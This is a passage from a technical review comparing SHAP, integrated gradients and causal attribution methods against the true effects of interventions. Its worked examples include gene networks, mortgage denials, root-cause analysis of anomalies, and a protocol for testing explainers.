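CIG ranks the root cause first, which is wrong for this patient, while causal Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients get the order right. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that CIG concentrates credit on root causes and may underweight important intermediate features. They suggest a later version could spread indirect effects more evenly along the path.

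The benchmark suited CIG in other ways. Its graphs were no deeper than the two steps CIG can follow. When there were 464 or more features, Michiels and colleagues saved time by computing causal Shapley values with only 4 random feature orders and 10 background cases, instead of 10 and 50. Their version of conditional SHAP assumed normally distributed features, although many of the equations were nonlinear. However, CIG did not depend on having the true equations. Its correlations hardly changed when they replaced these with equations learned from the data.

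The true effects in this benchmark are effects on the model's output, so they exclude the direct effect of any feature that the L1 penalty removed from the model.

### Gene networks, simulated and real

Michiels and colleagues next used Dyngen, a program that simulates how transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) steer a cell's development. They generated 10,000 cells with 2,548 genes for each of five random seeds, then trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had developed. They scored each explanation by how highly it ranked the transcription factors that drove the simulation.

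CIG did best, and its ten highest-ranked genes were close to ideal. SHAP's partition explainer, which groups correlated features before dividing the credit, was the best of the seven ordinary methods. Correlations may therefore be enough to recover some of the credit for upstream genes, even without causal directions. Causal Shapley values and conditional SHAP were too slow to include.

CIG had the true gene network, and the test rewarded high scores for genes at the top of that network. Michiels and colleagues reply that the scores follow each cell's development, so they do not merely reproduce the network. This shows that CIG uses the data, but it does not show how much of CIG's lead comes from the network alone.

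Their third experiment used real immune cells from eight lupus patients. Researchers had treated some of the cells with interferon-β, a signalling protein that triggers antiviral defences. A neural network learned to tell treated cells from untreated ones using the activity of 6,941 genes. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these genes, so Michiels and colleagues gave CIG an approximate one from OmniPath, a database of known gene interactions. To check the results, they built a second graph with SCENIC, a program that infers which transcription factors regulate which genes.

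On the SCENIC graph, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, ranked root genes below genes one to three steps downstream. CIG ranked the root genes higher. It was also better at identifying the transcription factors that responded to interferon, with an enrichment score two to three times as large as those of the other methods.

This is direct evidence that a common version of SHAP can favour downstream features in a model trained on real data. However, the root genes in this experiment do not cause what the model predicts. Interferon treatment changes the genes, but altering a gene would not change whether a researcher had treated the cell. A root gene is at the start of the cell's response, like the first symptom of an illness. The experiment with simulated cells has the same limitation, because altering a gene does not change how much simulated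 time has passed. Of the three experiments, only the random-graph benchmark has features that cause the target.

Some root genes may also have ranked low because their signal was weak, regardless of their position in the graph. The median cell had detectable activity in only about 500 genes, and transcription factors are often among the less active ones. Integrated gradients started from a baseline of zero, so a gene with a reading of zero got no credit in that cell.

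The group of root genes was also fairly small, because only the 155 transcription factors that SCENIC found could start a chain. DeepSHAP's ranks for the root genes varied between training runs, with a typical standard deviation of 19 percentile points, compared with 11 for CIG and 28 for random ranks.

The older methods did better on a different test, finding genes whose activity differed significantly between treated and untreated cells. The table shows the percentage of such genes among each method's top choices for three of the seven cell types.

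| Cell type and number of top genes | CIG | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cells, top 10 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| B cells, top 100 | 64 | 94 | 90 |
| CD4 T cells, top 10 | 34 | 96 | 96 |
| CD4 T cells, top 100 | 61 | 91 | 89 |
| Dendritic cells, top 10 | 48 | 100 | 96 |
| Dendritic cells, top 100 | 67 | 92 | 89 |

Michiels and colleagues explain that upstream regulators rarely show large changes themselves. A laboratory that wants a marker of interferon treatment should therefore prefer DeepSHAP's list, while one looking for genes that control the response might start with CIG's. But the researchers did not switch off any of CIG's top genes to check whether they control the response, so some of those that showed no clear change may be mistakes.

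CIG's top genes also matched known biological pathways, which Michiels and colleagues count in its favour. In dendritic cells, each match involved only two to six genes, and many were the same widely active transcription factors, such as MYC and JUN. The matches included the responses to both low oxygen and interferon, so they are limited evidence that CIG found this particular cause.

Removing or reversing arrows in the graph made CIG's results worse, but adding false arrows had almost no effect, presumably because the fitted equations gave most of them little weight. However, even an arrow with zero effect can change asymmetric Shapley values.

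### Race and mortgage denials

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, compared SHAP with estimated direct and indirect effects in 89,465 mortgage applications from New York State. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. In the study's causal graph, race is the root cause. It affects debts, income, loan size relative to the property's value, and credit score, and these mediators in turn affect the lender's decision.

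Rajamanickam estimated the direct effect by comparing the denial rates Black and white applicants would have if both groups had the finances of white applicants from similar areas. The indirect effect is how much Black applicants' denial rate would change if their finances went from those typical of white applicants to those typical of Black applicants.

| Quantity | Percentage points | 95% interval |
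|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 7.9 | Not given |
| Direct effect | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect effect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| SHAP credit for race | 0.8 | Not given |

Rajamanickam concludes that SHAP understates even the direct effect because it credits the indirect effect to the mediators. That explains why SHAP's figure of 0.8 is far below 7.9, but not why it is below the direct effect of 1.9, since holding the mediators fixed should remove only the indirect effect. SHAP's figure is also within the interval for the direct effect, so the two estimates may not disagree.

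The direct effect compares two groups, while a SHAP value compares one applicant with the average. Suppose that being Black simply added 1.9 points to an applicant's risk of denial. Black applicants were 7.5% of the total, so marginal SHAP would give race about 1.8 points for each Black applicant and −0.1 for each white applicant. The mean absolute value over everyone, which SHAP's bar plot shows, would be only 0.26 points.

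Rajamanickam does not say which version of SHAP the study used or how it averaged the scores. In this simple model, 0.8 corresponds to a direct effect of about 0.9 points if it is the average for Black applicants, or 5.7 points if it is the mean absolute value over all applicants. SHAP's credit for race could therefore be too low or too high.

The causal estimates also have problems. The public data do not include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the lender's stated reasons for denied ones. The inferred scores therefore contain information about the decision itself. A model can use them to recognise some of the denials, which probably raises the SHAP score for credit score and distorts the estimated effects.

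The study also allows for unmeasured factors, such as inherited wealth, that affect both finances and denials. But its proof assumes that applicants who have certain finances are denied at the same rate as applicants in general would be if someone assigned them those finances. Inherited wealth would break that assumption, much as the inherited tendency to high blood pressure distorted salt's score, so the 1.9 points could be too high or too low.

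### House prices and COVID-19

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* compares SHAP with probabilistic causal impact on a company's house-valuation model, which was trained on millions of examples. A simplified version for New York has 25 variables and 99 arrows. The researchers drew the graph with experts in the field, then extended it where the data contradicted it. SHAP gave almost all the credit to a few variables far downstream, which the paper likens to summaries of the outcome. Probabilistic causal impact spread credit more evenly over the upstream variables.

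The result fits the idea that SHAP favours proximate features. But the paper withholds the variables' names under a confidentiality agreement, and each method's chart shows that method's top variables, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two distributions. The true effects are also unknown, and the paper presents the comparison as a feasibility test.

The paper describes the disagreement as consistent with its smaller examples, but the disagreement in its chain $X \to M \to Y$ is in the opposite direction. In that chain, conditional SHAP gave the two causes equal credit, while probabilistic causal impact gave more to the nearer one. The reversal might come from a different version of SHAP or from the structure of the larger graph, but the published results do not show which.

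One study suggests that a feature's place in the graph sometimes matters little. *Causal connections between socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19 in the USA* (Banerjee, Paul and colleagues, 2022) used causal Shapley values to explain boosted trees that predicted infection rates in US counties from 13 characteristics. The researchers sorted the characteristics into five groups, from earlier to later causes, then shuffled the order of the groups 20 times.

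The scores of the three most important features (the share of non-white residents, population density and average commuting time) changed little, while those of the less important features varied much more. In the original order, the share of non-white residents was at the start of the graph and the other two top features were at the end, so neither end had a clear advantage.

In the running example, by contrast, reversing the arrow between salt and blood pressure reverses their ranking. In a linear model with two features, causal Shapley values give the root half of its indirect effect, so the order matters little if that effect is small compared with the direct effects. This may have been true of the leading county characteristics, but nobody knows their real effects, and stable scores can still be wrong. Some rankings did change when Banerjee and colleagues tried other causal orders for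 separate regions. On the West Coast, the share of employed residents ranked in the top three under two orders but not under a third.

### Permutation importance and SAGE

A bar chart of average SHAP values is one way to rank features over a whole dataset. Ewald and colleagues used permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows when a feature's values are shuffled. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen retrained the model without the feature. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's total reduction in error among its features, and it has marginal and conditional forms.

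The table applies these measures to the root cause and its mediator in the running example, using the ideal predictor, $M + 0.5R$, and squared error. The last row is the variance in $Y$ that an experimenter would cause by setting each feature at random over its usual range.

| Measure | R | M | R's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.50 | 4.00 | 11% |
| Retraining without the feature | 0.13 | 1.00 | 11% |
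| SAGE, marginal | 0.75 | 2.50 | 23% |
| SAGE, conditional | 1.19 | 2.06 | 37% |
| Variance from setting the feature | 2.25 | 2.00 | 53% |

All four importance measures give the mediator a larger share of the credit than an experiment would. The gap is widest for permutation importance and retraining. In a linear model, shuffling a feature raises the squared error by $2\beta^2$ times the feature's variance, where $\beta$ is its coefficient. $M$ has twice the coefficient and twice the variance of $R$, so its importance is eight times as large. Retraining gives the same ratio because each feature accounts for half of the other's variance, which makes both importances smaller than under permutation by the same factor.

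Without the direct arrow from $R$ to $Y$, the first three measures assign no credit to the root cause, and conditional SAGE assigns it a quarter of the total. This matches Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's simulations, where proxies usually ranked low.

Measurement error can reverse these rankings too. If the blood pressure reading has an error of variance 1, permutation importance is 2.0 for salt and 1.5 for the reading.

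### Results that could have been different

Some of these findings confirm the mathematics of the methods, while others depend on the data or the trained model.

| Finding | Follows from the definitions? |
|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP matches a linear model's direct effects | Yes |
| Integrated gradients give zero to root causes the model ignores | Yes |
| CIG ranks root causes by their total effects | Yes, in linear systems if the graph is correct and shallow enough |
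| SHAP credits race with much less than the total gap in denials | Largely, if the study used marginal SHAP |
| Conditional SHAP has larger errors than marginal SHAP against total effects | No, another graph could reverse this |
| DeepSHAP ranks root genes below downstream genes | No |
| SHAP concentrates on a few downstream variables in the house-price model | No |
| The leading county features keep their scores in most causal orders | No |

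The last three findings show where the credit went in real models, but not how much each feature should have received, because no one has measured how changing the features affects the outcome.

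## Finding where a fault began

Researchers can test explainers on faults whose source they already know, because they break one variable themselves and record it as the source.

### Symptoms can look like sources

Suppose the hospital screens patients for unusual readings of salt intake ($R$), blood pressure ($M$) and stroke risk ($Y$), and that $U_Y$ has variance 1 like the other noise terms. A simple anomaly score divides each reading by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Marginal SHAP then gives each reading its squared term in that sum minus 1, the term's population average.

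| What happened | Readings: R, M, Y | SHAP scores: R, M, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Salt intake rose by 4 | 4, 4, 6 | 15.0, 7.0, 7.5 |
| Blood pressure rose by 4 on its own | 0, 4, 4 | −1.0, 7.0, 2.8 |
| Salt intake rose by 2, and blood pressure had a noise of 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0, 3.5, 2.8 |

When salt intake rises by 4 and nothing else has gone wrong, the two symptoms still get about half the credit. Blood pressure, the mediator, scores 7.0 whether salt raises it or it rises on its own, perhaps because of a kidney problem. Its score alone therefore doesn't show whether the fault began with blood pressure or with salt.

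The last row follows an example from Janzing and colleagues' 2019 paper on outliers. Salt is 2 standard deviations from normal, while blood pressure is 2.12, because it reflects both the high salt and an ordinary amount of noise. An analyst who blamed the most unusual reading would pick blood pressure, the symptom, rather than salt, the source. Janzing and colleagues also prove that a symptom is seldom much more unusual than its source. For example, when a cause is at least as extreme as a one-in-100 event, the chance that its effect is as extreme as a one-in-2,000 event is at most 5%.

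### Attributing the outcome to noise terms

A rise that began at $M$ shows up in $M$'s own noise, and an inherited rise doesn't. This suggests a different calculation:

1. Fit each variable as a function of its direct causes.
2. For the abnormal case, subtract the fitted value from the observed one. The remainder is the variable's noise.
3. Substitute the equations into one another until the outcome depends only on noise terms. In the running example, $Y = 1.5U_R + U_M + U_Y$.
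4. Apply the Shapley formula with the noise terms as the players.

The noise terms are independent of one another, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree in the last step. The table shows the method applied to the two patients from the first section who both have $M = 3$, assuming $U_Y = 0$.

| Patient | Marginal SHAP: R, M | Conditional SHAP: R, M | SHAP on noise terms: $U_R$, $U_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
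| R = 3, M = 3 | 1.5, 3.0 | 2.63, 1.88 | 4.5, 0 |
| R = 0, M = 3 | 0, 3.0 | −0.38, 3.38 | 0, 3.0 |

Marginal SHAP gives blood pressure 3.0 in both patients. Attribution to noise terms gives it 3.0 only in the patient whose blood pressure rose on its own. In the other patient, it gives all the credit to salt. Asymmetric Shapley values produce the same split in a linear system like this one. Attribution to noise terms shows where the trouble began, which may differ from the best place to treat it.

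Janzing and colleagues attribute an outlier score instead of the outcome's value. The score is $S(y) = -\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of an outcome at least as unusual as $y$. If every noise term is known, the outcome is certain and the score is 0. Forgetting the terms one by one raises it to its full value. Given a set $T$ of known terms, the contribution of variable $j$ is

$$c(j \mid T) = \log P\bigl(S(Y) \ge S(y) \mid n_{T \cup \{j\}}\bigr) - \log P\bigl(S(Y) \ge S(y) \mid n_T\bigr)$$

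where $n_T$ stands for the actual values of the noise terms in $T$. The Shapley formula averages these contributions over all orders.

In this example, the outlier is a blood pressure of 3, and only high values count as unusual. With normal noise, 1.7% of patients have a reading of 3 or more, so the score is 4.08. For the patient with $R = 3$, the probability of such a reading is 50% given the salt intake alone and 0.13% given only that $U_M$ is 0. Salt therefore gets 5.00 and $M$'s own noise gets −0.92. The noise's score is negative because a reading this high is less likely when $U_M$ is exactly 0 than when it varies as usual. For the patient with $R = 0$, salt gets −0.92 and the noise gets 5.00.

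Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues developed this method further in a 2022 paper. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 version as a counterfactual question about how unusual the outcome would have been if some of the noise terms had taken ordinary random values.

Steps 1 and 2 can be informative on their own. Janzing and colleagues applied them to daily river flows in Lancashire, England, with three stations upstream of a confluence and one just below it. On 16 March 2019, the flow at the lower station was 9.58 standard deviations from its average, but only 2.39 from what the upstream flows predicted. The extra water had mostly come from upstream. Three days earlier, all four stations had high scores even after this adjustment. Janzing and colleagues suggest that heavy rain, a common cause missing from their graph, made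 one event look like four separate faults.

Yokoyama and colleagues compared noise-term attribution with LIME and four other methods that ignore causal structure. In their simulated time series, $X_1$ and $X_3$ affect $X_2$, and $X_2$ affects $Y$. They added a large disturbance to $X_1$ and used each method to explain the resulting error in a model's prediction of $Y$. Over 50 such anomalies, LIME and the other four almost never ranked $X_1$ first, and most of them tended to rank $X_2$ highest. Noise-term attribution identified $X_1$, using a causal graph inferred from the data.

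Yokoyama and colleagues explain that $X_2$ alone is enough to predict $Y$, which is the screening-off problem. Their experiment is direct evidence that LIME can miss an upstream source, but it didn't include SHAP and used only one graph, with the fault always at $X_1$. A method that always selects the mediator would have appeared very accurate if the fault had been at $X_2$.

### Sources of disease in individual patients

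Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model*, apply SHAP to the noise terms to explain the log odds of a diagnosis. They count a variable as a patient's root cause if it lies upstream of the diagnosis and its noise has a positive SHAP value. This differs from looking for outliers, because rarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a disturbance to cause disease.

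The GRCI algorithm needs no causal graph. It uses independence tests to find which variables are linked, then looks for a variable at the end of a causal chain, whose noise is independent of its neighbours. It records the noise, removes the variable and repeats the search until no variables remain. Because the amount of noise may depend on a variable's causes, GRCI also divides each noise term by its expected size. It then trains boosted trees to predict the diagnosis from the noise terms and explains the predictions with TreeSHAP, the fast SHAP algorithm for trees.

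Strobl and Lasko simulated 1,800 datasets and scored how closely each method's ranking of root causes matched the correct ranking, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

| Simulated data | GRCI | Earlier linear version | Conditional outlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, 2,000 patients | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 50 variables, 500 patients | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The "correct" ranking came from applying TreeSHAP to the true noise terms. The test therefore shows that GRCI recovers noise well, but it assumes that the definition of a root cause is right. Strobl and Lasko did not test SHAP on the raw features.

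GRCI also did best on two real datasets, but the standard for judging its answers was weaker. For diabetes, Strobl and Lasko treated age and blood glucose as the root causes and ranked them by how extreme each patient's values were. Doctors diagnose diabetes partly from blood glucose, so a method can score well by naming the variable closest to the diagnosis. GRCI assumes that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones.

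### Why counterfactuals can fail on rare values

An engineer who suspects a variable can ask whether the outcome would have been normal if that variable had been normal. A counterfactual answer keeps every other noise term at the value it had in the case being diagnosed, so the engineer must first estimate those values from a fitted model. Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions*, argue that this step is the weakness of this approach, because faults push variables outside the range of the training data, where the fitted model may be badly wrong.

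Suppose the hospital's model of blood pressure is accurate for salt intakes up to 2 but predicts a blood pressure of 2 for any higher intake. A patient with $R = 6$ and no noise in $M$ has $M = 6$. The model predicts 2, so the hospital attributes the other 4 to $M$'s own noise. When the hospital calculates what the same patient's blood pressure would be with $R = 0$, it keeps that noise and gets 4, but the true answer is 0. The hospital would wrongly conclude that correcting salt intake leaves most of the problem.

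Nagalapatti and colleagues propose a method called IDI, which draws $M$'s noise from ordinary patients instead. With $R$ set to 0, its estimate is usually within 1 of the truth, and it never uses the model's prediction at $R = 6$. For chains with additive noise, they prove an upper limit on the error of each approach. The limit for counterfactuals grows with the difference between normal and abnormal data, while the limit for interventions depends on the size of the ordinary noise. Counterfactuals can still do better when the noise is large and the model has the right form, as they did by a small margin in one of the paper's simulations.

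IDI first keeps only variables that are abnormal while their direct causes are normal. It then checks which of these, if set to a usual value, would bring the outcome back to normal. The filter can fail if two faults lie on the same path. For example, if salt and blood pressure both went wrong, IDI would discard blood pressure because its cause, salt, was also abnormal.

Nagalapatti and colleagues tested IDI on PetShop, a benchmark of slowdowns in a cloud service made of many connected components. The table shows the share of true sources that each method ranked first, for each of the three types of slowdown.

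| Method | Low latency | High latency | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome, no graph | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Traversal: abnormal variables with normal causes | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Counterfactual noise attribution (2022 version) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| IDI with counterfactuals | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| IDI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Noise-term attribution, the method that defines a source most carefully, did no better here than ranking variables by correlation. The comparison by Nagalapatti and colleagues suggests that the filter contributed more to IDI's success than its use of interventions, although they credit the interventions. Adding the filter to counterfactuals raised the scores by 0.30, 0.30 and 1.00, while switching from counterfactuals to interventions raised them by 0.20, 0.20 and 0.

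Results differed on simulated data. With one fault and linear equations, counterfactual noise attribution always ranked the source first. Its score fell to 0.30 with nonlinear equations and to 0 when the noise was not additive. IDI scored 1.00 and 0.60 in those two settings. Traversal scored 0.50, 0 and 0 across the three settings. The researchers had added abnormal values to variables that barely affected the outcome, and traversal has no step for ruling these out. Correlation never ranked the source first. Each setting had only ten runs, so small differences mean little.

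Graph-based attribution also has practical limits. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) studied changes in the averages of business metrics, not single anomalies. In their simulations, a related Shapley method failed when the graph had wrong or missing arrows. It was also unreliable with about 30 observations, even when the graph was right.

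### Faulty readings and faulty mechanisms

A high blood pressure reading may also come from a broken cuff. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, distinguish each variable's true value from its recorded value. A mechanism fault changes the true value, and the disturbance spreads downstream, while a measurement fault changes only the recorded value.

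Suppose a patient has $R = 0$, a true blood pressure of 0 and $Y = 0$, but the hospital records $M = 4$. Subtracting fitted values gives a noise of 4 for $M$ and −4 for $Y$, because $Y$ is far lower than expected from the recorded blood pressure. Noise-term attribution therefore identifies two faults, although the only fault is in the recording of $M$.

Suhr and colleagues' method, CALI, favors explanations with fewer failures. It fits each variable to its direct causes in a way that limits the influence of outliers. For each suspicious reading, it compares how likely the whole record would be with a mechanism fault, with a measurement fault and with no fault. If the blood pressure reading is wrong, the rest of the record fits once plausible values replace that reading. CALI cannot distinguish the two kinds of fault in a variable that affects no others, because a mechanism fault there doesn't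 change the rest of the record.

In records of New York taxi trips, CALI classified a distance of 9.4 miles as a measurement fault, because the trip lasted 0.2 minutes and cost $2.50. It classified some $52 fares as mechanism faults. These fares were correct, but trips to or from JFK airport have a flat fare of $52, so the usual link between distance and price did not apply.

### SHAP on an autoencoder

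Suhr and colleagues also tested AE-SHAP, a method that uses no causal graph. It uses SHAP to divide an autoencoder's anomaly score among the input features. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual case.

One test used the Causal Chambers benchmark, which contains data from a physical device with a known causal graph. With strong faults, CALI ranked about 90% of the sources at the top when it was given the true graph, and AE-SHAP did equally well. AE-SHAP beat CALI when CALI had to learn the graph from data.

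The Sachs dataset, which measures 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, was much harder. The table shows what share of each method's top choices were true sources. In the first column of scores, the number of choices equals the number of faults.

| Method | Causal graph | Top choices | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-SHAP | None | 0.279 | 0.435 | 0.573 |
| Autoencoder error without SHAP | None | 0.269 | 0.412 | 0.548 |
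| CALI | Learned | 0.236 | 0.438 | 0.620 |
| Noise-term scores | Reference | 0.236 | 0.412 | 0.544 |
| CALI | Reference | 0.192 | 0.402 | 0.587 |

With 11 variables and one fault per case, random guessing would score about 0.09 in the first column. AE-SHAP's lead there is small compared with the reported uncertainty, and CALI with a learned graph scores higher in the top 5. The autoencoder's error alone does almost as well as AE-SHAP, so most of AE-SHAP's success comes from the autoencoder.

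The running example suggests why an anomaly detector might find sources without knowing the arrows. Replace the simple anomaly score with one that measures how unusual the combination of readings is:

$$A = R^2 + (M - R)^2 + (Y - M - 0.5R)^2$$

This is the sum of the squared noise terms. With normal noise, it depends only on the joint distribution of the readings, so a detector could learn it from data alone. Marginal SHAP on the readings gives

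$$\phi_R = R\,(U_R - U_M - 0.5U_Y) - 1, \qquad \phi_M = M\,(U_M - U_Y) - 1, \qquad \phi_Y = Y\,U_Y - 1$$

Attribution to noise terms gives each variable its squared noise minus 1.

| Fault | Readings: R, M, Y | SHAP on readings: R, M, Y | Noise terms: R, M, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt rose by 4 | 4, 4, 6 | 15, −1, −1 | 15, −1, −1 |
| Blood pressure rose by 4 on its own | 0, 4, 4 | −1, 15, −1 | −1, 15, −1 |
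| Cuff recorded 4 instead of 0 | 0, 4, 0 | −1, 31, −1 | −1, 15, 15 |
| Salt rose by 4, and Y had a noise of 2 | 4, 4, 8 | 11, −9, 15 | 15, −1, 3 |

The simple score gave the symptoms about half the credit when salt rose by 4, while this score gives them none. SHAP on the readings also handles the broken cuff better than noise-term attribution. SHAP fails in the last row, where it multiplies a moderate noise in $Y$ by the large value $Y$ inherited, so the symptom ranks above the source. An autoencoder's error is only loosely related to $A$, but it also tends to grow when readings break their usual relations.

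Several features of the tests may have helped AE-SHAP. Suhr and colleagues point out that the Causal Chambers graph is at most two steps deep, so disturbances could not spread far. Half of the injected faults were measurement faults, which don't spread at all. When the researchers simulated one kind of fault at a time, many methods located measurement faults well, but CALI and noise-term scores did best on mechanism faults. In the Sachs data, the reference graph may have hurt the causal methods' results because it leaves out the real system's feedback loops. CALI did better on most localisation measures with a graph it had learned.

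Whether SHAP misses sources therefore depends on which model it is explaining. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every feature, so unlike a model trained to predict one outcome, it can't ignore a source whose effects pass through a mediator. But this advantage did not carry over to Suhr and colleagues' main simulations, which used random graphs of 15 variables. There CALI did best with the true graph and came a close second with a learned one, ahead of AE-SHAP.

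## How to test an explainer against the effects of interventions

A fair test of an explainer needs a standard independent of the explainer. A simulation can provide one, because whoever writes the equations can carry out any intervention and record how the outcome changes. The following protocol uses small simulated systems to test whether a method gives a mediator more credit than its effect justifies and, if so, whether the excess comes from the trained model or the explainer.

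### Step 1: choose the yardstick

Before looking at any scores, the tester chooses whether to compare them with direct effects, total effects or fault sources. An auditor needs direct effects, a doctor needs total effects, and an engineer tracing a failure needs the fault source. If the tester chooses afterwards, almost any method can look good. In the running example, marginal SHAP reproduces the direct effects exactly but misses two thirds of salt's total effect.

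Some published tests use criteria that favour one answer from the start. In one of the simulated datasets in *Causal SHAP*, diet and sleep affect heart disease risk through body mass index. The paper's criterion is that a good method should score body mass index highest because it is the direct cause. A method that favours the proximate variable therefore passes, whatever the sizes of the effects.

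Sun and colleagues modified the graph by splitting each variable into copies with one outgoing arrow each, so that each copy's credit equals the credit for its arrow. They then used asymmetric Shapley values on the split graph as the correct answers. This benchmark suits their own method, which also assigns credit to arrows.

The tester should also record the exact version of each method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting feature attributions, says the choice between marginal and conditional expectations is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. For LIME, the bins and the kernel width matter as much. All methods should use the same baseline. Wang and colleagues gave every method the same background case so that different backgrounds could not affect the comparison.

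### Step 2: simulate a system and vary one part at a time

The running example can serve as the starting system. A tester might simulate 10,000 patients for training and another 1,000 to explain, then vary five parts of the system separately:

- the number of mediators between salt and stroke, for example 1, 3 and 9
- the strength of the direct path from salt to stroke, for example 0, 0.5 and 1
- the variance of the mediator's noise, for example 0.1, 1 and 4
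- the variance of the error in measuring the mediator, for example 0, 1 and 3
- the strength of a hidden cause that affects both the mediator and the outcome

Changing several parts at once would make the results hard to interpret, because different problems can produce the same chart. For example, salt gets a marginal SHAP score of zero either if it has no direct effect on stroke or if a hidden cause of blood pressure and stroke cancels its coefficient.

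Linear equations make the results easy to check by hand, but the tester should repeat the experiment with curved relationships and interactions. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) offers a tool for this. It randomly draws causal models from a class the user specifies, along with data, questions about observations, interventions or counterfactuals, and the correct answers. Panayiotou and colleagues built it because existing benchmarks often rely on a handful of handmade datasets, and conclusions from these may not hold elsewhere. Random drawing also makes it harder to pick a system that suits a favoured method, although the tester still picks the class.

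### Step 3: explain the true function and trained models

The tester first explains the true function, $f = M + 0.5R$, to see how the explainer behaves without training errors. The tester then explains models trained on the simulated data, such as a penalised regression, boosted trees and a neural network. Any difference between these models' scores and the true function's scores comes from training.

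For the patient with $R = M = 1$, marginal SHAP assigns 67% of the credit to the mediator $M$ when it explains the true function. $M$'s total effect is only 40% of the sum of the two total effects (1.0 out of 2.5), so by this measure its credit is 27 percentage points too high. If an L1 penalty has reduced the model to $f = M$, the mediator gets all the credit and the excess is 60 points, of which 27 come from the explainer and 33 from training.

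Measurement error can hide the explainer's contribution. If the blood pressure reading has an error of variance 1, the best predictor is $0.5M' + R$, and the mediator gets 33% of the credit, 7 points too little. Here training moves the share by 33 points in the opposite direction. Someone who tested only this model would find a slight bias toward the root cause and miss that two larger effects had nearly cancelled.

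A recent large comparison didn't make this separation. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, trained a neural network on simulated datasets to predict the effect of intervening on each feature. To compare the network with SHAP, they simulated 500 systems of each of several kinds, trained boosted trees on the simulated data and correlated the SHAP scores with the true effects. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. In every setting, the features' plain correlations with the outcome tracked the true effects at least as well as the SHAP scores did.

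In one of their smaller examples, a cause affects the outcome only through a mediator, and its SHAP importance was low despite its large effect. They report similar results for other versions of SHAP. But even an ideal predictor would ignore that upstream cause, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap between effect and importance came from the trees and how much from SHAP.

### Step 4: compute the true effects

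To find the total effect of raising $R$ from 0 to 1, the tester runs the intervention in the simulation:

1. Draw the noise terms for many patients, say 100,000, and save them.
2. Set $R$ to 0 for every patient, then compute $M$ and $Y$.
3. Set $R$ to 1 for every patient, then recompute $M$ and $Y$ with the same noise.
4. Average the change in $Y$.

The answer is 1.5. Reusing the noise removes most of the random error. To find the direct effect, the tester computes $Y$ in the third step with $M$ held at its values from the second, which gives 0.5.

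The tester should record the change in the model's prediction as well as the change in $Y$. With the penalised model $f = M$, the same intervention raises the prediction by 1.0 but the outcome by 1.5. A test based only on predictions would miss the direct effect that the model failed to learn.

The size of the intervention also changes the effects an explainer is tested against. Flaxman and colleagues move each feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. In the running example, this move changes $Y$ by 3.0 when applied to $R$ and by 2.83 when applied to $M$, so the mediator's share of the total effects is 49% instead of 40%. A doctor who can cut salt intake by a fixed amount needs effects per unit, while a ranking of what matters across a population should account for how much each feature varies.

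If features interact, the effect of one depends on the values of the others. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, simulated three interventions and computed the outcome for all eight combinations. They estimated each intervention's share of the joint effect both from its effect when applied alone and from Shapley values over the combinations. The two methods were equally accurate when the effects were additive, but when interactions were strong, the shares based on single effects had an average error about 9 percentage points larger. The "true" shares were themselves Shapley values, which favoured the Shapley estimates, but the result still shows that single effects can be a poor benchmark when features interact.

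### Step 5: score the explanations

Rank correlation, which Michiels and colleagues used, is one option, but it ignores the size of the differences. In the running example, conditional SHAP, causal Shapley values and asymmetric Shapley values all rank $R$ first, which matches the order of the total effects. All three get a perfect score, even though the mediator's share of the credit ranges from 42% to 0%.

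A second measure is therefore needed, the mediator's share of the credit minus its share of the yardstick:

$$\text{excess}_M = \frac{|\phi_M|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|} - \frac{|e_M|}{\sum_j |e_j|}$$

$\phi_j$ is the score for feature $j$, and $e_j$ is the effect of moving that feature from its average to the patient's value. Georgiades and Varnava use the same kind of share and describe two ways to summarise it over a population. The first averages each person's share, which counts everyone equally, but the shares are erratic for people whose scores are all close to zero. The second computes the share from the average absolute scores, which gives more weight to unusual people. The last column of the table uses the second.

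| Method | M's share, patient with R = M = 1 | Excess over total effects | Excess over direct effects | Excess over total effects, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 67% | +27 | 0 | +25 |
| Conditional SHAP | 42% | +2 | −25 | +11 |
| Causal Shapley | 33% | −7 | −33 | +4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0% | −40 | −67 | −9 |

The single patient makes conditional SHAP look more accurate than it is. Its excess is 2 points for that patient but 11 points over the whole population, where causal Shapley values come closest to the total effects.

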